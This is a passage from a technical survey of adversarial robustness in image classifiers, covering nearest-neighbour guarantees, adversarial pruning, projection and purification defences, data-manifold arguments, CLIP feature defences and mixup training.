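These guarantees apply to one input and one set of stored examples. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) studied robustness as the number of stored examples, n, grows without limit. They define the robustness radius of a classifier at x as the distance from x to the closest input that gets a different label. Astuteness at radius r is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a robustness radius of at least r. It equals robust accuracy measured against a perfect attack.

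Their first theorem concerns regions where the same input could belong to either of two classes. If k stays fixed while n grows, the robustness radius there shrinks to zero. The proof fills the neighbourhood of x with many small, separate balls, each of which eventually contains at least k examples. In any one ball, there is some chance that the k nearest neighbours of the centre all have the less likely label. With enough balls, this almost certainly happens in at least one, and the attacker only has to move the input to that ball's centre.

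For example, if the less likely label has probability 0.1 near x, then with k = 1, 29 balls give a 95% chance of at least one failure. For k = 3, the probability per ball is 0.001, and reaching the same 95% chance takes about 3,000 balls. For k = 5 it takes about 300,000, so a larger k increases the number of balls needed but does not rule out failure.

Accuracy does not show this weakness. If every input has a 10% chance of the less likely label, the best possible classifier is right 90% of the time. A single-neighbour classifier approaches 82% accuracy, but its astuteness at any positive radius approaches zero.

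The second theorem of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri shows that if k grows at least on the order of √(d·n·log n), where d is the number of input dimensions, kNN becomes robust wherever the Bayes optimal classifier is robust. The Bayes optimal classifier picks the more likely label at every point, and no classifier is more accurate. For accuracy alone, k can grow much more slowly. Robustness needs more neighbours because the vote must be right at every point the attacker can reach, not just at most of them.

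The required k is impractical for images. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, the formula gives about 23,000 neighbours before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Each digit has only about 6,000 images, so most of the votes would come from the wrong classes. At the same d, k would fall to 1% of the data only with about 150 million images. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri agree that this k is too large to use. They leave open whether it is necessary, since neither theorem covers values of k between a constant and this rate.

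### Removing examples instead of adding neighbours

The one-neighbour guarantee suggests a cheaper remedy. Suppose the defender deletes stored examples until any two with different labels are at least 2r apart. If an input lies at distance a from an example of its own class, every other-class example must be at least 2r − a away. Putting this into the guarantee gives

(b − a)/2 ≥ (2r − a − a)/2 = r − a

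An input very close to a stored example of its own class is then safe against perturbations of size up to almost r, but an input at distance r or more from every stored example of its class has no guarantee.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri choose which training examples to keep by checking their labels. They count a label as reliable if a clear majority of a moderately large group of neighbours shares it. With the settings in their experiments and 2,000 training examples, the group has about 157 members, and more than 95% of them must share the label. They keep every example whose own label is reliable and matches the reliable labels of all the examples within the chosen radius. They then delete as few of the others as possible to separate the classes. They prove that, with high probability, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier using the remaining examples has nearly the intended robustness radius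 where data are dense and one label is clearly more likely.

In their tests, pruning beat ordinary single-neighbour classification at every attack strength on two low-dimensional datasets. On MNIST ones and sevens it did slightly worse against weak attacks and better against strong ones. They used weaker attacks than the exact one, including a straight-line move, so their accuracies are upper bounds.

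Yang and colleagues use a simpler pruning method, which they call adversarial pruning. It keeps the largest possible set of examples in which any two with different labels are at least 2r apart. For example, suppose r is 1 and three positive examples are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with a negative example at 1.5. The negative example is less than 2 away from each positive one, so the method deletes it and keeps the three positives.

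To find the set, they build a graph that links any two examples that have different labels and lie too close together. They then look for the fewest examples whose removal breaks every link. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm solves this efficiently. With three or more classes, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary. The remaining examples are still separated by class, so the guarantee holds despite any extra deletions.

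Pruning requires some inputs to be closer together than others. If all inputs consist of zeros and ones, any two different inputs are 1 apart in l-infinity, so Yang and colleagues first transform such data with a method like principal component analysis. In their experiments, pruning consistently made kNN, decision trees and random forests more robust, and it beat adversarial training on several datasets. Adversarial training is a weaker baseline here than for neural networks, because these classifiers have no loss to minimise over weights.

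### When the guarantees become optimal

The Bayes optimal classifier is the wrong target if the aim is robustness. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) give an example in which the more likely label alternates so quickly along a line that every input is within r of a switch. The Bayes optimal classifier has zero astuteness at radius r, while a classifier that always predicts the same label has astuteness one half.

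Yang and colleagues therefore defined a different target, the r-optimal classifier. It assigns each label a region, keeps the regions more than 2r apart, and maximises the probability that an example falls in the region for its own label. No classifier has higher astuteness at radius r. Adversarial pruning does the same with a finite training set instead of the distribution.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that the approximation works in the limit. A method is r-consistent if, given enough data, its astuteness at any radius slightly below r comes as close as one likes to the best possible value. Their results cover two classes:

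- If the classes are more than 2r apart, kNN is r-consistent as long as k becomes a vanishing share of n. Even k = 1 is enough.
- If the classes are closer or overlap, adversarial pruning followed by kNN is r-consistent under the same condition on k.

The result for separated classes follows from the bound r − a. As the training set grows, the distance a from a typical input to its nearest own-class example approaches zero, so the guaranteed radius approaches r. This is consistent with the theorem about fixed k, because separated classes have no region where the label is uncertain.

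Not every local method has this property. A histogram classifier divides the space into cells and takes a vote in each. Suppose the positive examples lie between 0 and 0.25, the negative ones lie between 0.5 and 1, and both classes are equally common. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 never contains an example, so the classifier labels it negative by default. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can push every positive example above 0.15 into that cell, which reduces astuteness to 0.8. A single-neighbour classifier puts its boundary near 0.375, which the attacker cannot reach.

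Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested the theory with exact attacks on the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents in a plane. Without noise, at an l-infinity radius of 0.1, the astuteness of the one-nearest-neighbour classifier approached 1 as the data grew, while the histogram classifier's approached 0.5. When noise blurred the crescents, one-nearest-neighbour with pruning reached an astuteness of about 0.8 at a radius of 0.09, compared with 0.7 for the pruned histogram.

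They conclude that, for methods like these, adversarial examples come mostly from the training algorithm and not from the data. The proofs support this in the limit of unlimited data but give no rate of convergence. If natural images fill a surface with m dimensions, the distance to the nearest of n examples shrinks roughly as n^(−1/m), so halving it takes 2^m times as many images, or about a million times as many for m = 20. The half-moons dataset doesn't test this because it has only two dimensions.

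### What class separation does and does not imply

The argument for robustness is simplest when the classes are separated. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) contains a theorem that if two classes are more than 2r apart, a classifier exists that is both perfectly accurate and robust at radius r, and whose underlying score changes slowly. One can build such a score from the distances to the two sets of possible inputs:

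f(x) = (distance to the negative set − distance to the positive set) / (2r)

Moving x by a distance t changes its distance to each set by at most t, so f changes by at most t/r. A positive input is at distance zero from its own set and more than 2r from the other. After a perturbation of length r, it is still closer to its own set, so f remains positive. This is the one-neighbour guarantee with a = 0 and b = 2r, for a classifier that has stored every possible input.

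Real image classes seem to be some distance apart. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri consider it implausible that different classes lie very close together in practice. The exact mean of 2.475 that Sitawarin and Wagner report for MNIST threes and fives is some evidence for this. Moving an input onto the nearest training image of the other digit always fools a single-neighbour classifier, so that image must be at least 2.475 away on average. But the theorem requires every pair to be far apart, and an average does not rule out a few very close pairs.

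Even perfect separation would not make a classifier trained on a finite dataset robust. Suppose the classes are at least 4 apart, and a test image is 3 from its nearest own-class example and 4.5 from the nearest other-class one. The guaranteed radius is half the difference between those distances, or 0.75. If the image lies directly between the two examples, a perturbation of just over 0.75 changes the label. The theorem guarantees a radius of 2 because it assumes complete knowledge of both classes, whereas the training set has gaps.

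The separation between classes measured on a dataset is also only an upper bound on the true separation, because adding images can reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it. Separation in pixel space does not guarantee separation in feature space, because a network can map images from different classes to nearby features.

### Projection never increases a distance

Projecting features onto a set allows a different kind of guarantee. Let C be a closed convex set, such as the convex hull or the span of some stored features, and let P(u) be the point of C nearest to u. For any two points u and v,

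‖P(u) − P(v)‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖

The first step of the proof is to show that, for any point z in C, the directions from P(u) to u and from P(u) to z form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so (u − P(u)) · (z − P(u)) ≤ 0. If the angle were smaller, a short step from P(u) towards z would stay in C and come closer to u, so P(u) would not be the nearest point.

Now write e for P(v) − P(u). Applying the inequality to u with z = P(v), and to v with z = P(u), gives

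(u − P(u)) · e ≤ 0 and (v − P(v)) · e ≥ 0

Subtracting the left-hand inequality from the right-hand one gives (v − u − e) · e ≥ 0, so ‖e‖² ≤ (v − u) · e. The right-hand side is at most ‖v − u‖‖e‖, and dividing by ‖e‖ gives the result, ‖e‖ ≤ ‖v − u‖.

So if a classifier gives the same label to every point within a distance m of P(φ(x)), the system keeps its label for all pixel changes shorter than m/L. Without projection, the same argument gives m′/L, where m′ is the corresponding distance around φ(x). Projection improves the guarantee only if P(φ(x)) lies further from the classifier's boundary than φ(x) does, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

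### Why this does not protect a retrieval defence

The inequality allows a perturbation that runs along the set to keep its full length. When features with 256 dimensions are projected onto the span of ten neighbours, random noise keeps about √(10/256), or 20%, of its length. An attacker who can move the features in any direction can choose a perturbation inside the span, which keeps its full length. The same is true of a convex hull until the projected point reaches the hull's edge. Tests with random noise therefore greatly overstate the protection that projection gives.

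The feature extractor also acts before the projection. If it stretches a pixel change of 0.1 by a factor of 26, the projection is applied to a feature change of 2.6. The projection can remove the part of that change that points away from the set, but it cannot shrink the rest back to 0.1.

The inequality also requires C to stay the same, but a retrieval defence builds C from the neighbours of the attacked input. Suppose the stored features are (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1), and the defence projects each input onto the line segment between the two nearest the input. It maps (1.99, 0.5) to (0, 0.5) and (2.01, 0.5) to (4, 0.5), which increases the distance between them from 0.02 to 4, a factor of 200.

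The triangle inequality guarantees that the K nearest examples stay the same as long as the features move by less than half the difference between the distances to neighbours K and K + 1. In a large database this difference is tiny. If the tenth neighbour is 5.00 away and the eleventh is 5.02 away, the guarantee covers only movements smaller than 0.01.

A weaker condition is more useful. If the Kth-nearest example of the right class is at feature distance c, and the nearest example of any other class is at distance b, then all K neighbours keep the right label for pixel changes shorter than

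(b − c)/(2L)

The hull may still change, but only to another hull of right-class examples. If the classifier labels every point in every such hull correctly, the prediction is safe. Both parts of this condition are hard to meet. The Kth-nearest example is further away than the nearest one, so b − c is smaller than b − a, and someone would have to verify the classifier on every hull the search might produce. Unlike the distance inequality, this condition would also cover Zhao and Cho's attention step, because that step always returns a point in the hull.

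### Choosing the subspace in advance

Fixing the set before any input arrives removes the jumps. The set is then usually a subspace found during training, and the question is whether projecting onto it loses anything a robust predictor needs.

*Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu, 2025) proves a result for data from multi-index models, in which the expected output depends on only a few weighted sums of the input's many coordinates. Those sums define the relevant subspace. The theorem assumes that the sums and the output are statistically independent of the rest of the input. Under l2 perturbations and squared error, some function of the sums alone then does at least as well in the worst case as any predictor in the class under study.

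The proof replaces any predictor f with h, the average of f over all inputs that have the same relevant sums. f's response to the irrelevant part was unrelated to the output, so on average it only increased the squared error. An attacker gains nothing by perturbing the irrelevant part, because h ignores it. The worst-case error of h is therefore no larger than that of f.

This result concerns the best achievable predictor, which may still be poor. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues note that an attacker can put the whole budget into the relevant direction and shift the input of h by the full ε. In this model, projection does not make the best achievable predictor worse, but it does not weaken an attack along the subspace.

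The theorem makes robust training less demanding. A two-layer network can first find the relevant directions by ordinary training, and then only its second layer needs adversarial training. Once it has the directions, the number of further examples it needs does not depend on the number of input dimensions, d. When the inputs are Gaussian and the output is a polynomial, finding the directions takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d if there is only one relevant direction. The corresponding result for several directions requires a number that grows with d².

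Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 100 dimensions, one relevant direction and an attack budget of 1, about a tenth of the typical input length. Networks that started from the true direction had considerably lower error under attack than networks trained adversarially from scratch. Starting from an imperfect estimate of that direction, obtained by ordinary training, also helped.

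The independence assumption excludes most image data, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. Suppose the output equals one pixel, and a second pixel is always identical to it. Under an l2 budget of ε, a predictor that uses only the first pixel can change by up to ε. A predictor that averages both pixels is equally accurate on clean inputs but can change by only 0.71ε, so the more robust predictor uses a pixel outside the relevant subspace. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also show that the theorem fails for l-infinity budgets.

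### Sparse components and linear certificates

For linear classifiers, one can compute the guarantee after a fixed projection exactly. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, project an image x to Wx, where W comes from principal component analysis or a sparse version of it. In the sparse version, each component uses only a few pixels. A two-class linear classifier with weights u then has a margin m(x), the amount by which its score favours the right class. Its label cannot change if

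- ε < m(x) / ‖Wᵀu‖₁ for an l-infinity budget
- ε < m(x) / ‖Wᵀu‖₂ for an l2 budget

The vector Wᵀu gives how strongly each pixel affects the score. An l-infinity attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, so the most the score can change is ε times the l1 norm of Wᵀu, the sum of its absolute values. For several classes, the same test applies to the difference between the right class's score and each other class's score.

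Sparsity can greatly increase the l-infinity guarantee. Suppose the score depends equally on all 784 MNIST pixels and the weights have an l2 length of 1. Their absolute values then sum to 28, so a margin of 1 guarantees a budget of 0.036. If the score depends equally on only 39 pixels, about 5% of them, with the same l2 length, the sum is 6.2 and the guarantee rises to 0.16. The l2 guarantee is 1 in both cases.

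The bound given by Steunou and colleagues does not support their claim that sparsity also improves the l2 guarantee. The bound depends on the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, which is 1 for ordinary components. Sparse components also have length 1 but need not be at right angles to each other, so their factor is at least 1. Sparsity does not necessarily improve the l-infinity guarantee either, because the classifier combines 100 to 200 components, and a sum of many sparse components can depend on nearly every pixel.

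Their experiments used a small non-linear network after the projection, so the exact certificates do not apply to the classifiers they tested, and they report no certified accuracies. On MNIST, under FGSM with an l-infinity budget of 0.1, accuracy was below 80% with ordinary components and above 95% with sparse ones. At 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse components and close to chance with ordinary ones. The pattern was similar under PGD and when classifying greyscale CIFAR-10 images as aeroplanes or frogs. Clean accuracy was nearly the same for both versions.

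The advantage was smaller under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so part of it may come from differences in how well gradient attacks work on the two versions. The l2 tests are weak evidence because the budgets stopped at 0.2, while fooling even an undefended MNIST network took a mean l2 perturbation of about 1.4 in Sitawarin and Wagner's tests. Steunou and colleagues did not compare their method with adversarial training, and they leave combining the two to future work.

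## Do adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, and would a better model of it help?

Projection removes only the part of a perturbation that leads away from the model of the data, so it helps little if attackers can fool the classifier without leaving the data manifold. It also does harm if ordinary images lie far from the model. Researchers have tested both points on images and on artificial data whose manifold they know exactly.

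### Concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, the inner with radius 1 and the outer with a larger radius. Every point on either sphere is a legitimate input, so the data manifold is known exactly. The trained networks classified most random points correctly, yet most of those points were close to a point that the network misclassified.

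Gilmer and colleagues trace this to geometry. They prove an upper bound on the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error, given the share of the sphere that the network misclassifies. For a given share, this distance is largest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere where one coordinate exceeds some value t. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.045, so a typical point is about t away from the cap. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere starts at t = 0.10, and one that covers a millionth of it starts at t = 0.21. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, so by comparison even very rare errors are close to almost every input.

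An attacker who moves along the sphere to such an error stays on the manifold, so projecting the result onto the sphere changes nothing, and only a classifier with fewer errors would help.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises theorems that extend the same geometry to balls and cubes. If a classifier divides such a shape into a few regions of reasonable size, most points lie close to another region. But images do not fill a sphere or a cube evenly, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this argument as unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

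*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that makes almost no errors on natural or adversarial points from the spheres after training on a modest number of points. The method relies on the fact that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius r are nearly always about r√2 apart.

This fact makes an ordinary neighbour vote fail. With R = 1.3, two inner points are about 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point about 1.64, and two outer points about 1.84. A new outer point is therefore closer to the stored inner points than to the stored outer ones, and the vote mislabels it. The same happens for any R above 1 unless the store is enormous. Knowing the manifold's shape helps far more in this case than having samples from it, because a classifier that measures only an input's length, with its boundary at 1.15, makes no errors and withstands any perturbation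 shorter than 0.15.

### Directions that lead off the manifold

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) stresses the codimension, the dimension of the whole space minus that of the manifold. If CIFAR-10 images filled a manifold of, say, 50 dimensions, there would be 3,022 independent directions off it. A network can learn a decision boundary that separates the classes well on the manifold but misclassifies points just beside it.

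Stored examples are useful against exactly this kind of attack. Suppose the manifold is flat and the perturbation δ is at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the distance from the attacked input to each stored example xᵢ satisfies

‖x + δ − xᵢ‖² = ‖x − xᵢ‖² + ‖δ‖²

Every squared distance grows by the same amount, so the order of the neighbours stays the same however long δ is. On a curved manifold this holds only approximately, and only for small perturbations and nearby examples. The result also applies only to a search on raw pixels, because a feature extractor can turn a pixel change that leads off the manifold into a feature change towards another class.

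Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers are robust if the stored examples cover the manifold densely enough, and that adversarial training in balls around the data uses samples inefficiently. Dense coverage can require a very large number of examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves that a one-nearest-neighbour classifier reaches 99% robust accuracy for l-infinity budgets up to δ/2 if some classifier is robust at δ and the store holds at least 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples, where d is the number of dimensions. For δ = 0.1 and only ten dimensions, that is 370 billion examples. The theorem does not assume that the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, and adding that assumption could greatly reduce the number.

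In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) looked for adversarial examples both on and off the data manifold. They used synthetic pictures of letters, for which they knew the manifold, and real image sets, for which they trained generative models to approximate it. Such a model turns a short code into an image, and the on-manifold attack changes this code instead of the pixels. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold, which supports the premise of projection, but the attack on the code also succeeded. A perfect projection would therefore stop the ordinary attack but not the on-manifold one. Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, which more or better training data should reduce.

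Whether an attack visibly leaves the manifold also depends on how one models it. In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) altered 512 ImageNet pictures to fool CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures and captions to give each picture a feature vector similar to that of its caption. They then compared the pictures' probabilities under several models before and after the attack. A strong generative model of pixels assigned similar probabilities to the clean and adversarial pictures. The two groups were much further apart in CLIP's feature space. This is not very surprising, because an attack on CLIP has to disturb its features to succeed. An attacker who knew that the defender was checking those features could try to keep them looking normal.

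### Do clean images lie inside the hull?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that new images almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data, even though the hull is a much larger set than the manifold. In their experiments on standard image sets, the share of test images inside the hull fell towards zero as the number of dimensions grew, both for pixels and for features from neural networks.

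A point lies outside the hull if it extends further in some direction than every stored example. Suppose all points are random, with d independent coordinates that each have a standard deviation of 1. In the direction of a new point x, x extends about √d. The stored examples extend in that direction by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1, and the largest of n such amounts is about √(2 ln n). With 50,000 stored examples in 256 dimensions, x extends about 16 and the furthest stored example about 4.7, so x is far outside the hull. The store would need more than 10⁵⁵ examples before this one direction stopped separating x from the hull.

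Being outside the hull does not always matter, though, because a point can be outside it and still very close. If all the data lie on a circle, a new point is outside the hull of the stored points however many there are, because the lines between stored points run inside the circle. With 100 evenly spaced stored points on a circle of radius 1, the new point is at most 0.0005 from the hull. The distance to the hull is what matters for projection, and it depends on how densely the stored examples cover the data and how strongly the manifold curves.

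For image features, this distance is probably large. A hull of ten neighbours has at most nine dimensions, so in a 256-dimensional feature space projection discards whatever is particular to the input in the remaining 247, whether it came from the attack or the original image. If a clean image's features lie 5 units from the hull and an attack adds 1 unit, removing the attack also removes 5 units of genuine detail. This may be why Zhao and Cho's network lost accuracy on clean images, although they did not measure distances to the hull.

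In *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) assume almost the opposite, that if a model has some robustness, the adversarial examples for a set of clean examples all lie within the hull of that set. They justify this with a two-dimensional sketch in which each attack moves an example toward the boundary with another class, so the example stays among the data.

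The sketch is misleading in high dimensions. Each clean example is normally a corner of the hull, and most directions from a corner lead out of the hull. A quarter of all directions from the corner of a square lead inside, compared with an eighth for a cube and fewer than one in a thousand for a ten-dimensional cube. Attack directions are not random, but they would have to follow the data closely to stay inside the hull. If all adversarial examples did lie inside the hull of the training data, projecting onto that hull would leave them unchanged. Only projection onto a smaller hull, such as that of a few neighbours, could remove any of the perturbation.

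Wang, Zhou and colleagues use the assumption to prove that attacks reduce the variation in features between images, and their measurements on CIFAR-10 show this reduction. The measurements don't confirm the assumption, because features can move closer together without staying in a hull. Their defence adds random variation back to the mean and spread of each feature channel. Under the CW attack, it raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of four adversarially trained models from below 1% to between 64% and 84%. But when they fine-tuned one of these models with the defence and tested it with AutoAttack, accuracy rose from 46.8% to at most 47.1%.

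### Which directions do attacks use?

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, use the network to compute a small set of directions in pixel space for each image. The network's ReLU units replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Each ReLU layer gives one direction, which they compute by taking the change the layer makes to its input and carrying it back to the pixels through the transposed weights of the earlier layers, ignoring the earlier ReLUs. Their MNIST network gives seven directions, out of 784 dimensions, after they rewrite its pooling layers as ReLU layers.

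They ran AutoAttack on the undefended network with a perturbation of up to 10% of each image's l2 length, or about 0.92 for a typical digit. The attack succeeded on 28.01% of images. When they removed the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven computed directions, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing seven random directions instead gave a median success rate of 25.42%.

Seven random directions contain on average less than 1% of a perturbation's squared length, so it is odd that removing them had any effect. Many of the attacked images were probably just across the decision boundary, where a tiny change can restore the correct label. This would also explain part of the fall to 9.20%, but the large difference between the two results shows that the computed directions matter.

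The experiment is still far from being a defence. Johnson and Rim removed the directions from the perturbation alone, which a defender never sees separately from the image. Removing them from the whole image would also delete part of the digit. They also did not rerun the attack with the removal in place, and an attacker who knew about the removal could look for a perturbation in the other 777 dimensions. Those dimensions seem to matter, because steps along single computed directions, up to three times the budget, fooled the network on only 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random vectors. When Johnson and Rim trained a network to resist changes along these directions, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 71.5% to 88.5%, while ordinary adversarial training with 40 PGD steps reached 93.7%.

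The network is sensitive along the seven directions, which change with its weights and the input. They need not lead off the data manifold, but a network trained only for accuracy may well become sensitive to changes in directions where the data hardly vary. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* shows how useful such directions can be. It sorts the 3,072 principal components of CIFAR-10 by how much the images vary along them, then trains networks on selected components only.

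| Components kept | Share of variance | Test accuracy of a standard network |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

Most of the information that a standard network needs is therefore in directions that account for 2% of the variance. A defence that projects images onto the high-variance directions would discard that information and reduce accuracy on clean images.

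A robust classifier can't use much of this information anyway. Suppose a colour value typically varies by a quarter of the full range. The last 1,024 components then contribute an l2 length of only about 0.2 to an image, and two images differ there by about 0.28. The robustness tests allow a perturbation of 0.14, which is enough to move each image halfway to the other in these components. With only the first 16 components and those after the 512th, a standard network still reached 86% accuracy, but robust accuracy was only 35%, compared with 62% for a network built for robustness and given complete images. The 17th to 512th components appear to matter most for robustness, and a defence that removes the wrong components would reduce both accuracy and robustness.

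### Generative models instead of stored neighbours

In principle, a generative model can fill the gaps between stored examples. PixelDefend uses one, but Defense-GAN (2018) comes closer to an exact projection. It trains a generator to turn random codes into images. For each input, it then searches for the code whose image is closest and classifies that image instead of the input.

Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs on MNIST, as the work on on-manifold attacks would suggest. A perfect search for the closest output would have returned those images unchanged, and the defence's accuracy would have been zero. Accuracy under their attack stayed at 55% because the actual search was inexact and often returned a different image.

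*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie et al., 2022) introduced diffusion purification, which adds enough random noise to the input to mask the perturbation. A diffusion model, trained to turn noise into pictures, then removes the noise step by step. Each step moves the pixels towards images that are more probable under the model, so the process moves the input towards the manifold but doesn't search for the closest point on it. Adding more noise masks larger perturbations but also erases more of the picture.

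Nie and colleagues reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255. The defence is hard to attack because it is random and gradients through its many steps take a lot of computation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked it using PGD, with gradients computed through an approximation of the process and averaged over many random draws. This brought accuracy below 50%, still much higher than PixelDefend's 9%.

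### Correcting CLIP's features

In CLIPure, Zhang, Bi and colleagues purify features instead of pixels. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its feature vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the class whose caption is most similar. CLIPure changes the picture's vector before this comparison. One version, CLIPure-Diff, moves it towards vectors that are probable under a diffusion model of CLIP's features. Another, CLIPure-Cos, moves it towards the vector of the unfinished caption "a photo of a." This version needs no generative model, so it is two or three orders of magnitude faster than generative purification.

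Zhang, Bi and colleagues report robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with 71.7% and 59.6% for the best earlier results they cite. They support the method with a formula suggesting that purification is less likely to fail in spaces where clean and adversarial inputs are easier to tell apart. But the formula gives only a lower bound on the risk of failure, so the actual risk could still be large when the bound is small.

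The faster version is so simple that one can work out what it does to the scores. Let z be the picture's vector, t₀ that of the unfinished caption and t_c that of class c, all of length 1. Following the gradient of the similarity between z and t₀ always gives a weighted sum az + bt₀. Apart from a common factor, the score of class c becomes

a(z · t_c) + b(t₀ · t_c)

In the second term, only the weight b depends on the picture. If a is positive, the correction can't change the order of two classes whose captions are equally similar to the unfinished caption. An attack that has made a cat look more like "dog" than "cat" to CLIP therefore survives unless "cat" is closer to the unfinished caption than "dog" is. If the process ran until the similarity was as high as possible, every picture would end up with the vector t₀ and the same label.

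This step therefore seems unlikely to undo most attacks, so the high scores need another explanation. Zhang, Bi and colleagues call AutoAttack the strongest adaptive attack, but it does not adapt to a particular defence. An attack designed for CLIPure could push the features so far past the boundary that the correction would not bring them back.

### What happened when others re-tested CLIP defences

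Two comparisons from 2026 cover similar defences, but neither reports a score for CLIPure. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier defences alongside their own. One of them, AOM, makes several noisy copies of the input, averages their features and moves the input's features to a point slightly beyond that average. ReACT-CLIP does the same but estimates from each input how much noise to use and whether to make a correction. A third method, from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025), changes the input's pixels to move its features as far as possible from where the attacker left them.

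The table gives accuracy in per cent under a ten-step PGD attack, averaged over 12 datasets. The columns after the first show l-infinity budgets.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Xing and colleagues | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| AOM | 50.6 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 30.8 | 13.3 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

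AOM's correction is too small for strong attacks but large enough to lower accuracy on clean pictures by 16 points. Malik and colleagues conclude that no fixed amount of correction suits all attack budgets.

All the attacks on these three defences are computed against plain CLIP, without the correction, and this shows in the results. AOM is more accurate at 1/255 than on clean pictures, probably because the attack pushes the features away from the right class and the correction reveals that class by reversing the push. ReACT-CLIP's accuracy hardly changes when the budget grows sixteenfold, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. Malik and colleagues argue that real attackers often have the public model without knowing what the user has added to it. That is a reasonable scenario to test, but the 59.8% is little evidence of how well the defence would work against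 an attacker who does know. Xing and colleagues themselves note that adaptive attacks have circumvented earlier test-time defences.

In the other comparison, Fu and Zhang's *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the best results came from COLA, which maps a picture's features into the subspace of the class captions' features. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, COLA scored 77.2% under PGD at 1/255 and 87.9% on clean pictures. An exact projection onto the span of all the caption vectors can't explain this gain, because CLIP's scores depend only on the products z · t_c, and the projection leaves these products, and therefore the picture's label, unchanged. Any improvement must come from leaving out part of that span or from COLA's other step, which matches picture and caption features by optimal transport, a method for pairing two sets of points with the smallest total distance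 between them.

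## Does mixing training examples make a classifier robust?

Local mixup, which Zhao and Cho used to prepare their classifier for points inside the hull, is a variant of a more common training method. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, train a network on weighted averages of random pairs of images. The method needs no neighbour search and no stored examples at test time. Each training example is a mixture of two images and of their labels:

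image: λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ  label: λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The weight λ comes from a Beta distribution with parameter α. If α is 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If α is close to zero, λ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so mixup is almost the same as ordinary training.

For example, suppose a cat image has three pixels with values (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and a dog image has (0.1, 0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.7, the mixture is (0.66, 0.32, 0.52) and its label is 70% cat and 30% dog. The loss is lowest when the network outputs these probabilities, so the network learns to change its output gradually along the line between the two images.

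Unlike most of the defences so far, mixup improves accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the error of an 18-layer network from 5.6% to 4.2% with almost no extra computation. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues also tried mixing each image with one of its 200 nearest neighbours. This gave an error of 4.98%, compared with 4.24% for random partners and 5.53% without mixing. They did not repeat this comparison under attack, so it does not show which partners are better for robustness.

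### Mixing features instead of pixels

Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, mix the features inside the network. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a layer at random from a fixed set, which can include the input itself.
2. Run two random batches of images through the network up to that layer.
3. Mix the two sets of features, and the labels, with the same λ.
4. Run the mixed features through the remaining layers and compute the loss.
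5. Update all the weights, including those of the layers before the mixing.

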